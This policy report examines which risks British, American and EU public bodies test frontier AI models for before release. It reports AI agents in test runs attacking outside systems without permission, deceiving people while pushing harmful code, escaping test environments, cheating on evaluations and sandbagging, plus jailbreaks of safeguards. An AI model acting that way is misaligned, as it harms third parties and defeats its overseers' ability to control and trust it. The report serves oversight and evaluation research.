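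Testers could start with an earlier version before the final model exists, then check whether the finished one behaves differently. They could also test after release, as the American agreements allow, but by then the public is already using the product and the company has more to lose by changing it. Biological uplift trials are slow, so a short testing window hurts the domains ministers have prioritised as well as those they have left out.

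How early the companies actually deliver their models is not public in either country.

### Who may publish

The public learns little about a domain from a test that nobody reports. UK ministers have generally declined to say which models AISI has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

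Asked whether AISI had assessed Grok, xAI's chatbot, for harms before its launch, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, gave much the same answer, saying that the institute regularly tests models "across leading labs". In March, when an MP asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, Narayan (2026) again cited commercial and security reasons. An outsider can't tell from these replies whether xAI refused a test, passed one or never received a request.

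Ministers have disclosed some information about AISI's access. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Narayan said that AISI gets pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWEEK reported. He did not name xAI or Meta. In another answer, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister said AISI engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. Engagement could mean a full test or a phone call, so both statements may be true.

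Companies also publish results on the testers' behalf. In September 2025, NIST announced security work with OpenAI and Anthropic and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the resulting improvements. A company can confirm what it fixed, which a tester often can't, but it also chooses which findings to publish and how to word them. Transformer noticed that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The documents don't show whether CAISI found none, the companies left its findings out, or the government wanted them kept secret.

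### Terms that remain unknown

Freedom-of-information requests do not seem to have produced the text of a testing agreement in either country. The nearest British result concerns the OpenAI memorandum. When Valliance, a consultancy, asked what had come of it, the technology department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). That reply covers the wider partnership on using AI, not AISI's testing of OpenAI's models, which rests on a different arrangement.

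The US government did release the memorandum between its energy and commerce departments, which lists their forms of cooperation, but no company is party to that agreement. A developer could object that releasing its own agreement would reveal how it protects its models, and for some clauses that would be a fair objection. The list of risk domains would probably be much less useful to a competitor or a hacker than those clauses.

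The texts of the American agreements aren't public, so outsiders don't know how they define a "major" model, or whether a company has to mention a model it intends to use only internally. They also don't know whether a company can accept the cyber test and decline another, whether it can veto publication, or whether it must do anything when testers find a danger. The published British memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so a binding contract on confidentiality, for example, may exist alongside them, though nobody has confirmed this.

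### Government's list or the companies' list

There is good evidence that governments set the list of domains. Kyle told AISI to concentrate on the most serious risks and left bias to other programmes. In the US, companies signed agreements covering a range of risk areas, and the government later changed the agreements to match its own directives. Google DeepMind put emotional harm on its public list of research topics, but AISI did not. These events would be hard to explain if companies were mainly responsible for the narrow remit.

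Developers have most of the power in their agreements with AISI. The government described AISI's work as rooted in its partnerships with frontier companies in a statement to the UK Parliament on the institute's new remit. When an MP asked about making pre-deployment tests compulsory, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that AISI works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Another minister said AISI gets early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If that is right, AISI has a reason to avoid tests that developers would resent, even if no developer ever complains.

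A company can withhold the whole model, the version without safeguards, the finished product or the time to test it. It can also withhold its records of how people use the product, which would be the best evidence of emotional dependence. Under the memorandum, Anthropic already offers the British government data of this kind from its Economic Index, though the purpose is to help the government understand how AI is entering the economy.

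American companies may feel less free to refuse a test than the word "voluntary" suggests. The administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models and, Transformer reported, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But this pressure applies only in the domains officials care about, and no official has asked for a test of emotional dependence.

The government first chooses which tests to request, and that choice accounts for most of the gaps in the requests. No published case shows a company refusing an institute's request to test in a particular domain. A single documented refusal would increase the companies' share of the responsibility, but a refusal could easily stay private under current disclosure rules.

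On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering legal requirements. In the same letter, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident he was in the companies' own evaluations before release. A legal duty to submit models would stop companies from withholding them, but ministers would still choose what AISI looks for unless the law also listed the domains to be tested.

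## What the institutes have tested

The institutes' published work is the best evidence of what testers do once ministers have chosen the risk domains and companies have handed over a model, although both institutes withhold some results.

### Two joint tests from late 2024

In late 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each company their findings before its model was released and published a summary two to four weeks after the release. Neither government had yet issued its security remit, so these tests are a useful baseline.

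NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same domains except safeguards. The testers asked the models exam-style questions, gave them tools and multi-step tasks, and had scientists watch them work. Machine learning experts also tried to write jailbreaks for Claude.

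| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model (US; 100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
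| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The November and December results don't agree well, even though the institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had scored in November, including the upgraded Claude. In November none of the four solved more than 36% of the British apprentice-level challenges, but in December the best of them solved 46%. Over the same month the top score for improving a machine learning model fell from 57% to 49%. The testers may have changed the tasks or the software around the models, or scores may vary that much between runs. Either way, a lead of a few points in the table means little. The version of o1 the testers received also had trouble using tools, and NIST made no claim about how other versions would perform.

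In biology, the American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about research tasks. Claude did about as well as the comparison models and, on most question sets, far worse than human experts. It improved with access to bioinformatics software and sometimes beat the experts. The British institute also tested both models' biology skills but did not publish the findings. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American institute test o1 on biology, and the NSA and CISA helped on cyber. The security agencies were helping a civilian tester well before Executive Order 14409 gave them their own process.

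Neither test covered discrimination, privacy or manipulation. A summary on AISI's website from about the time of the renaming listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, and safeguards as the subjects of its model evaluations. It listed "societal resilience" separately, as research. So Hogarth was largely right that tests of models had been about security from the start. The institute had not published a pre-release test for bias, so what Birtwistle lost in February 2025 was the prospect of one.

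Of the domains in these tests, only software and AI development is missing from both governments' current remits. The tests in this domain measure how well a model can improve other models, an ability Theo Bearman wanted the NSA's designation process to cover.

### Cyber ranges

AISI has published more about cyber attacks than about any other kind of misuse. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take human professionals about 20 hours, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*.

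In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The model finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes this as "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. AISI calls the work pre-deployment testing, and it covered a domain in the institute's remit.

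A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The change from three successes to six in ten attempts is only modest evidence that the newer version was better. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a range on each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of sets of ten, and six times or more in about 38%. Finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because every earlier model had failed to finish it.

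The ranges are also easier than many real networks. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete a simulated attack from start to finish, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can create a model that is dangerously good at hacking without meaning to, which is a good reason to test every capable model for this ability.

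Cyber attacks may be easier to measure than bias, but work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that cyber scores also need careful interpretation. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a "solved" result may not mean that the model did what the testers wanted to measure. Its staff also found that a model solves harder tasks when given more computing time, so its score depends partly on how much time the tester allowed. Another team compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs worse than it could.

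### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

The institutes have published much less about chemical and biological weapons. On its list of posts up to 26 October 2026, AISI labels only two "Chem-Bio", both published that day. In one study, staff examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. They found the filtering "effective and selective", but further training might undo it. In the other, they asked whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers restrict who may use such tools, and those restrictions achieve less if an agent can rebuild a tool from a paper.

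Both study types of system rather than test a named frontier model before release. AISI's first technical post, in May 2024, covered chemical and biological capabilities in leading models, but later that year AISI withheld its biology findings. That decision suggests one reason the published record is thin. A detailed biology result could help an attacker in a way that a count of completed cyber ranges could not. The amount AISI publishes on a domain is therefore a poor guide to how much it tests.

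Safeguard tests are easier to follow, partly because companies describe them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that spot and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The institutes found vulnerabilities, and Anthropic strengthened the filters.

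Safeguard tests have had discouraging results. In late 2024 the American institute used publicly available jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases, and the British institute found it could routinely get past them too. By February 2026 the British institute had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In its summary of the Claude tests, NIST cautioned that developers and countries disagree about which requests are harmful. Scoring refusals therefore depends on someone's judgement of what a model should refuse, and testing for political bias would require a similar judgement.

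### Models that act without permission

By the end of 2025, AISI was testing for loss of control, which Kyle had treated as a future problem. In November it published evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developer or user intends. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

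AISI's most striking evidence came from 122 cyber runs in July 2026, which were meant to compare a new cyber range with an old one using seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about one in five), one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people along the way. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

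AISI counted 19 separate actions, but most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were not fully independent, because some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. The conditions were also unusual. The agents had internet access and no cyber filters, and in a number of runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not tell when an agent understood that its actions had real effects.

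On the day AISI published its account, a second independent tester reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This makes it less likely that a quirk of AISI's set-up explains the whole problem.

AISI designed the July test to show how a model could help a hacker, but the test revealed harm that no hacker had asked for. Testers who examine the cyber skills of agents will probably come across loss of control whether or not it is an official priority. Its omission from the American remit therefore matters less for discovering the risk, although a chance finding is no substitute for a planned test. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and asked METR, a private evaluator, to review the incident.

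By September AISI had run a planned test. It put a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, into a simulation and recorded how often the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

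OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion in the system card it published with Astra, reporting that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results may be correct, because OpenAI tested web browsing and office work, whereas AISI tested a hacking task with the filters off. They differ enough to show that "loss of control" is too broad to measure with one score. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a customer who wants an assistant to sort invoices, and AISI's is more relevant to a laboratory that lets agents attack test networks.

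AISI does not get to test every new model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, causing concern in Whitehall. The report relies on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Two months earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that AISI had early access to Anthropic's recent core models. Anthropic reportedly refused all pre-release testing of the model, so the case shows that access can end but not that the company objected to a particular kind of test.

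### Persuasion, honesty and politics

AISI labels five posts on the same list "Human Influence", and four of them date from after the renaming. Kyle's instruction on bias and freedom of speech evidently still allowed its staff to study how chatbots affect people's beliefs.

In September 2025, AISI researchers published a large study of people who use chatbots to look for political information, asking whether the answers inform or mislead voters. That December, *Science* published their large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. In June 2026, researchers from AISI and Oxford compared AI with skilled humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes this better evidence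 than a questionnaire about changed opinions, though the paper was still a preprint.

These experiments measure how well a model can persuade when somebody wants it to, but not whether an ordinary chatbot manipulates its users unprompted. AISI's work on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, comes closer to that question. In April 2026 its researchers found that the way a user phrases an input changes how sycophantic the model is. RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether a system says it is an AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech.

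AISI presents all of this work as research papers and benchmarks, not as pre-release tests of named models. RealityTest would probably be the easiest to turn into a pre-release test, because testers can put the same questions to any new model, while the persuasion experiments need large numbers of volunteers.

No title or summary on the list mentions emotional reliance on chatbots. Apart from the sycophancy study, the closest work is a survey-style project from September 2024 on whether people want AI to be more humanlike. The research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft may produce more relevant work.

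Other work on social effects is also exploratory. In February 2026 AISI ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. In July 2025 it took part in an international exercise that tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information. This is the closest its published work comes to a privacy test, but it covers what an agent reveals, not the personal data a company collects to train it.

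The criminal misuse team, which ministers did ask for, has also published mainly methods. In December 2025 AISI explained how it works with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated sexual images of children. In 2026 it described a way to measure how far text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. On this record, fraud has a dedicated team but no published pre-release result for a named model, so it is in much the same position as persuasion.

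### The American count

CAISI had published reports on only a few of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. The published reports include an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and, if CAISI's total counts its predecessor's work, the two joint summaries from 2024. Even if CAISI had published ten reports, three-quarters of its evaluations would have remained unpublished before the halt in June.

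The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret, because an "evaluation" could be one test or all the tests run on one model. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet summary alone covers four domains. Anthropic's account describes tests of several versions of the same filters, and CAISI may have counted each version separately. Forty evaluations might therefore cover forty models or perhaps a dozen. A table giving the number of models and the domains tested on each would settle this.

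The public reports on American models cover biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. None includes a chemistry result, although chemical weapons are one of the three examples in CAISI's remit. CAISI may well have tested models for this risk and kept the results private.

A lack of technical skill probably doesn't explain the short public record. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the centre's staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with their developers' intentions. The staff also study the tests themselves. The centre's NIST page features a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a problem AISI also found in its cyber tests.

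### Chinese models and political content

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, publishing reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These reports cover external tests of open-weight models. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the model files on 16 June.

In the Kimi K3 test, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to carry out attacks or develop ways of breaking into systems. Khanna's letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, adds that in August the model escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. An outside researcher, not a government body, reported the escape.

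The DeepSeek report, which included findings on censorship, is still the clearest case of a government testing a model's political content. Khanna thought it was a bad time for CAISI to stop publishing such results, because the editor-in-chief of the Communist Party's leading journal had predicted that AI would let the party directly reach audiences around the world.

CAISI has not published the same kind of assessment of an American model. Comparing American models with Chinese ones could show only whether the American models repeat Beijing's claims less often. An American model could get a perfect score on that test and still slant its answers about an American election. AISI's study of voters is closer to a general test of political content, because it examined whether chatbots mislead people, regardless of who built them. AISI has therefore examined political answers more even-handedly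 than CAISI, even though AISI's minister told it not to focus on freedom of speech and CAISI has an explicit political test.

### DualChem and the guidance on uplift

DualChem, which Scale AI published with CAISSI in October 2026, is the American centre's clearest public product in chemistry. Its 600 questions cover designing molecules, making them and handling information. The questions are realistic and have no obvious motive, whereas older benchmarks consist mostly of openly harmful requests. Sehwag's example was how to synthesise a protein.

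Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often when the reverse was true. According to FedScoop, they found no such relationship. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'. These results weaken the case for safeguards that rely on a model's own assessment of risk.

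Scale ran the models through the questions itself, and its figures describe models in general. DualChem is therefore not a pre-release test of a named model, and it doesn't show that CAISI has begun running one. Fenkell called it "another tool" for the government, which would have to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. If CAISI runs the questions on unreleased models from now on, the chemistry part of its remit will have a regular test, though outsiders may not learn the scores.

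CAISSI is also working on how to measure uplift. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments, due by 22 February, on a first draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It had earlier taken comments until 31 March 2026 on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In that draft, the centre observed that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and repeatable were only beginning to emerge.

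Advice on uplift trials is useful because they are easy to get wrong. Suppose 10% of people in a trial succeed without a model and 25% succeed with one. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points, so the model almost certainly helped. With 20 people in each group, the same success rates give an interval of roughly minus 8 to plus 38 points. A company could accurately describe that smaller trial as showing no significant uplift, and a critic could accurately describe it as consistent with a very dangerous model.

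Shared rules on group size, what the comparison group may use and how to report uncertainty would make such disputes easier to settle. They would apply equally to a trial of whether a chatbot helps a novice commit fraud. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the draft describes a method for testers without reporting results for any model.

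## Which risks no public body tests

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have publicly tested named models before release for hacking and biological risks, and AISI has also tested them for acting without permission. Other public bodies might cover the remaining harms, so a harm is a gap only if none of them covers it. Peter Kyle told Parliament in 2025 that other programmes were dealing with bias. NIST runs testing programmes outside CAISI, the US Department of Energy employs the country's nuclear weapons experts, and the European Union has had legal powers over the makers of the largest models since August 2026.

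A missing result can mean that nobody ran the test or that somebody ran it and didn't publish the findings. AISI tested OpenAI's o1 for biology skills in 2024 and withheld the results, so anyone who counted only published results would have wrongly recorded a gap in testing. Outsiders can rarely prove that a body did not run a test, but sometimes they can do so from the dates. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it on 3 September 2026, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, so it can't have tested the model before release.

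### Eleven domains and three governments

In the table below, "pre-release test" means that a public body examined a named model before release and someone has published that fact. "Research" covers published studies, question sets and exercises that gave no pre-release result for a named model. "Commissioned" means that the EU has advertised or awarded a contract to build a test. "Unclear" means that a body may well be responsible for testing the domain, or able to test it, but has not itself published a result for a named model. "No public evidence" means that no test appears in the published record, though one may still exist.

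The American column covers the federal bodies that run tests: CAISI, the rest of NIST, the energy department and the security agencies. It leaves out regulators and the courts. The last column gives examples of laws that apply to a harm but don't require a public body to test for it. The EU duty on developers does, however, require them to evaluate their own models.

| Risk domain | UK: AISI | US: federal testers | EU: AI Office and ENISA | Law without a public test |
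|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Pre-release test | Pre-release test | Test after release | EU duty on developers |
| Biological weapons | Pre-release test, findings withheld | Pre-release test | Commissioned | EU duty on developers |
| Chemical weapons | Unclear | Research | Commissioned | EU duty on developers |
| Nuclear weapons | Unclear | Unclear | Commissioned | EU duty on developers |
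| Loss of control | Pre-release test | Guidance only | Commissioned | EU duty on developers |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse material | Research | No public evidence | No public evidence | EU ban on systems that generate abuse material |
| Manipulation | Research | No public evidence | Commissioned | EU duty on developers |
| Discrimination | No public evidence | Research, on a stand-in task | Unclear | UK equality law; EU duty on developers |
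| Emotional dependence | Research planned | No public evidence | No public evidence | EU rule that chatbots identify themselves |
| Privacy | Research | Research, on a stand-in task | No public evidence | UK and EU data protection law |
| Election misinformation | Research | Research, on a stand-in task | No public evidence | EU labels for deepfakes |

Public bodies have openly tested named models before release in three of the eleven domains: cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of control. The number could be higher, because companies may mention other tests in their own documents.

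The gaps in public testing only partly match the gaps in the institutes' remits. Fraud is in the British remit and Kyle did not name manipulation, but the published work on both is research rather than tests. The Commerce Department's examples omit loss of control, for which the US has guidance but no published test. Chemical weapons are in both remits, and the best public evidence on them is still the DualChem question set that FedScoop described.

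Nuclear weapons are the hardest domain to grade. They fall within the American institute's remit, and the energy department's laboratories can help with tests. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the agreements of May 2026 allow for classified tests. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in any other domain, because a published list of questions would show an enemy which facts the government considers dangerous. The lack of a published score is therefore poor evidence that nobody has run a test.

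The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn more about the White House's framework for testing advanced models, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents might have shown whether the framework covers threats other than cyber attacks, such as nuclear or chemical weapons.

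Secrecy is much harder to justify for discrimination tests. A government would not help an enemy by announcing that it compared how a model ranks identical CVs with different surnames. A confidentiality term could still stop a tester from publishing a finding of bias. But both institutes published plenty of other work for years without reporting any discrimination tests, and the most likely explanation is that they ran few or none.

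### What Britain does about bias outside AISI

Kyle gave Parliament two examples of work on bias elsewhere in his department. One, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, he said "supports the development of socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". Such solutions change both the software and how people use it. For instance, an employer might retrain a CV-sorting tool and have a recruiter recheck every application near the cut-off.

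Work of this kind probably involves some testing, because showing that a remedy reduces bias requires measuring the bias first. But the people developing the remedy decide which system to measure. Kyle describes no requirement for frontier companies to give them unreleased models, and no government duty to examine such models.

Kyle's other example was AI assurance, meaning audits, certificates and similar checks of whether a system does what its supplier claims. He wrote that this work "ensures we're adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy". Adoption happens after release. An employer that pays for an audit may learn that a hiring product is unfair and buy a different one, which protects that employer's applicants. Other customers may never hear about the result, and the auditor can't change the model the product runs on.

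Kyle was right that the government is doing something about bias, but by his own account neither programme does what AISI would have done with a pre-release test. A published result from either programme on a named frontier model would change that judgement.

British regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office don't fill the gap either. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that they can't test a system before its release. They can act within their own laws on harms they learn about later, but some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act, the main law Ofcom would use.

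A hiring product might mark down an applicant's CV because of her surname. The Fairness Innovation Challenge may have helped someone design a fix, and the employer may have bought an audit. If she finds out, she can complain under equality law, or to the Information Commissioner's Office about the use of her data. None of these would have let a public official examine the underlying model before a software company built the product on it.

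### NIST's programme for wider harms

NIST has a programme that was meant to cover harms like these. It introduced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024, when the American institute still had "safety" in its name. NIST (2024) described ARIA as a research effort to help evaluators improve their methods and to fill gaps in measuring how technology "integrates with society". NIST runs it separately from the centre that tests frontier models.

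*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The pilot used three kinds of test. In model testing, the application answered a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users chatted with it and then filled in a questionnaire.

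The tasks were harmless substitutes for harmful ones. The instructions in NIST (2025) told red teamers to make a chatbot give away the plot of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Red teamers also tried to make a meal planner ignore a user's dietary restrictions, which stood in for "risks related to AI personalization such as harmful bias". A travel assistant stood in for systems that confidently state falsehoods, and the instructions suggested getting it to give a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu as an example of a successful attack.

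Biologists do the same when they replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one. The approach works reasonably well for privacy, because a chatbot that reveals a plot twist it should withhold may also leak a home address. It works less well for bias, because the recipe task checks whether a planner uses what it was told about a nut allergy, whereas a hiring tool that marks down a surname is using information it should ignore. An application could easily pass the recipe test and fail the hiring test. The travel task is also a rough substitute for election misinformation, since false claims about a candidate are often harder to check than a claim that a road crosses the Pacific.

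NIST's annotators read 508 conversations. In their first, uncalibrated ratings of whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times (15%). In the calibrated ratings, 49 of 267 judgements (18%) were that a rule had been broken. If trained readers often can't agree on whether a chatbot spoiled a television series, tests for subtler harms will need clear marking rules and several markers.

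NIST then combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. One anonymous meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users, and its overall score was 6.30. In all three examples that NIST published, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. This is a cautious rule, because good results on two tests don't offset a bad result on the third.

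The overall scores in NIST's pilot measure validity and reliability, meaning how well the answers met the task's requirements. NIST did not publish a score for bias or privacy, and it identified the applications in its examples by letter instead of by name. The pilot therefore gave the public a method but no information about whether a particular product discriminates.

ARIA came close to testing for two other neglected harms. Two annotators rated whether answers might seem confident, persuasive or evasive to a user, but made only 100 such ratings. The questionnaire also asked users whether they trusted the application and could rely on it. Their answers after a single chat about recipes reveal very little about emotional dependence, but a similar question asked again after a month of daily use could be part of a test for it.

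NIST continued this work after the Commerce Department gave the testing centre its narrower tasks. It published the pilot report in November 2025 and has also published the team's planning manual for similar evaluations. A more general draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comments until October 2026. Like the centre's November draft on uplift, it offers advice to other evaluators.

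### A public leaderboard without a test for harm

NIST's newest programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, will publish a leaderboard showing each model's name, its scores and how uncertain they are. That is more than the public gets from most of the testing centre's work on American models. NIST (2026), which set out the programme on 24 July, keeps the test data secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers. The programme began with three tests and the results of one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks.

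NIST announced that the first tasks cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These subjects have little to do with the harms in the table, and the tasks measure how well a model does a useful job. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

The design could still be useful for measuring harm, because anyone who accepts the rules may submit an original dataset and a task to go with it. A university could submit several thousand fictional CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and NIST could then run the companies' volunteered models on them. NIST might decline the dataset, since in the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much effect they are likely to have. Companies might also withdraw models that were about to score badly. Nobody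 is known to have offered such a dataset.

### Testing as a customer

The US government has come closest to asking for a bias test when buying software. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, partnered with CAISI to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them, and CAISI was to help it choose benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real government work. Separately, the GSA published a draft contract clause that would allow the government to assess "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

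"Bias" in that clause could mean treating people differently because of their race, or it could mean political slant. President Trump had already signed an order against what he calls "woke" AI in government, but FedScoop could not find out whether the new evaluations would look for political slant. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about the marking scheme or whether it would publish the results.

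A government customer has more leverage than a tester that relies on companies' cooperation, because a supplier that refuses the test can lose the contract. But many of the tools an agency considers will already be on public sale, so the test would usually come after release. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the clause, which protects federal agencies first. A test of how a chatbot summarises tax rules for officials would not show how a private employer's software ranks applicants. If the GSA adopts the clause and uses it to compare how a model treats different groups of people, the US entry for discrimination would improve from a stand-in task to an actual test.

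### The October practices

The American entry for loss of control is "guidance only" because of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, an October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA. It covers five stages of an incident, from preparation to reporting. It advises companies to give an AI agent only the access it needs and to limit its use of the internet. It also advises them to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to build ways to stop an agent quickly.

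The document recommends that companies test their own controls by attacking them, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. It also recommends working with independent evaluators. The agencies did not promise to do any of this themselves, and a company could follow all ten practices without a government tester ever examining its model.

CAISI and the NSA invite companies that have met their legal reporting duties to report incidents and near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. Near misses are valuable in aviation because they are much more common than crashes, and the same could be true of AI agents. Officials might use patterns in near misses to decide which test to build next. But the reports arrive after the event, and companies have little reason to send embarrassing ones.

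The practices are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they do, an insurer could ask about them, or a lawyer could cite them after an agent damages someone's computers. That would give companies a reason to run better tests of their own. The government has offered no similar guidance on, for example, monitoring a chatbot for signs that lonely users have come to depend on it.

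### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has legal powers of compulsion that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act.

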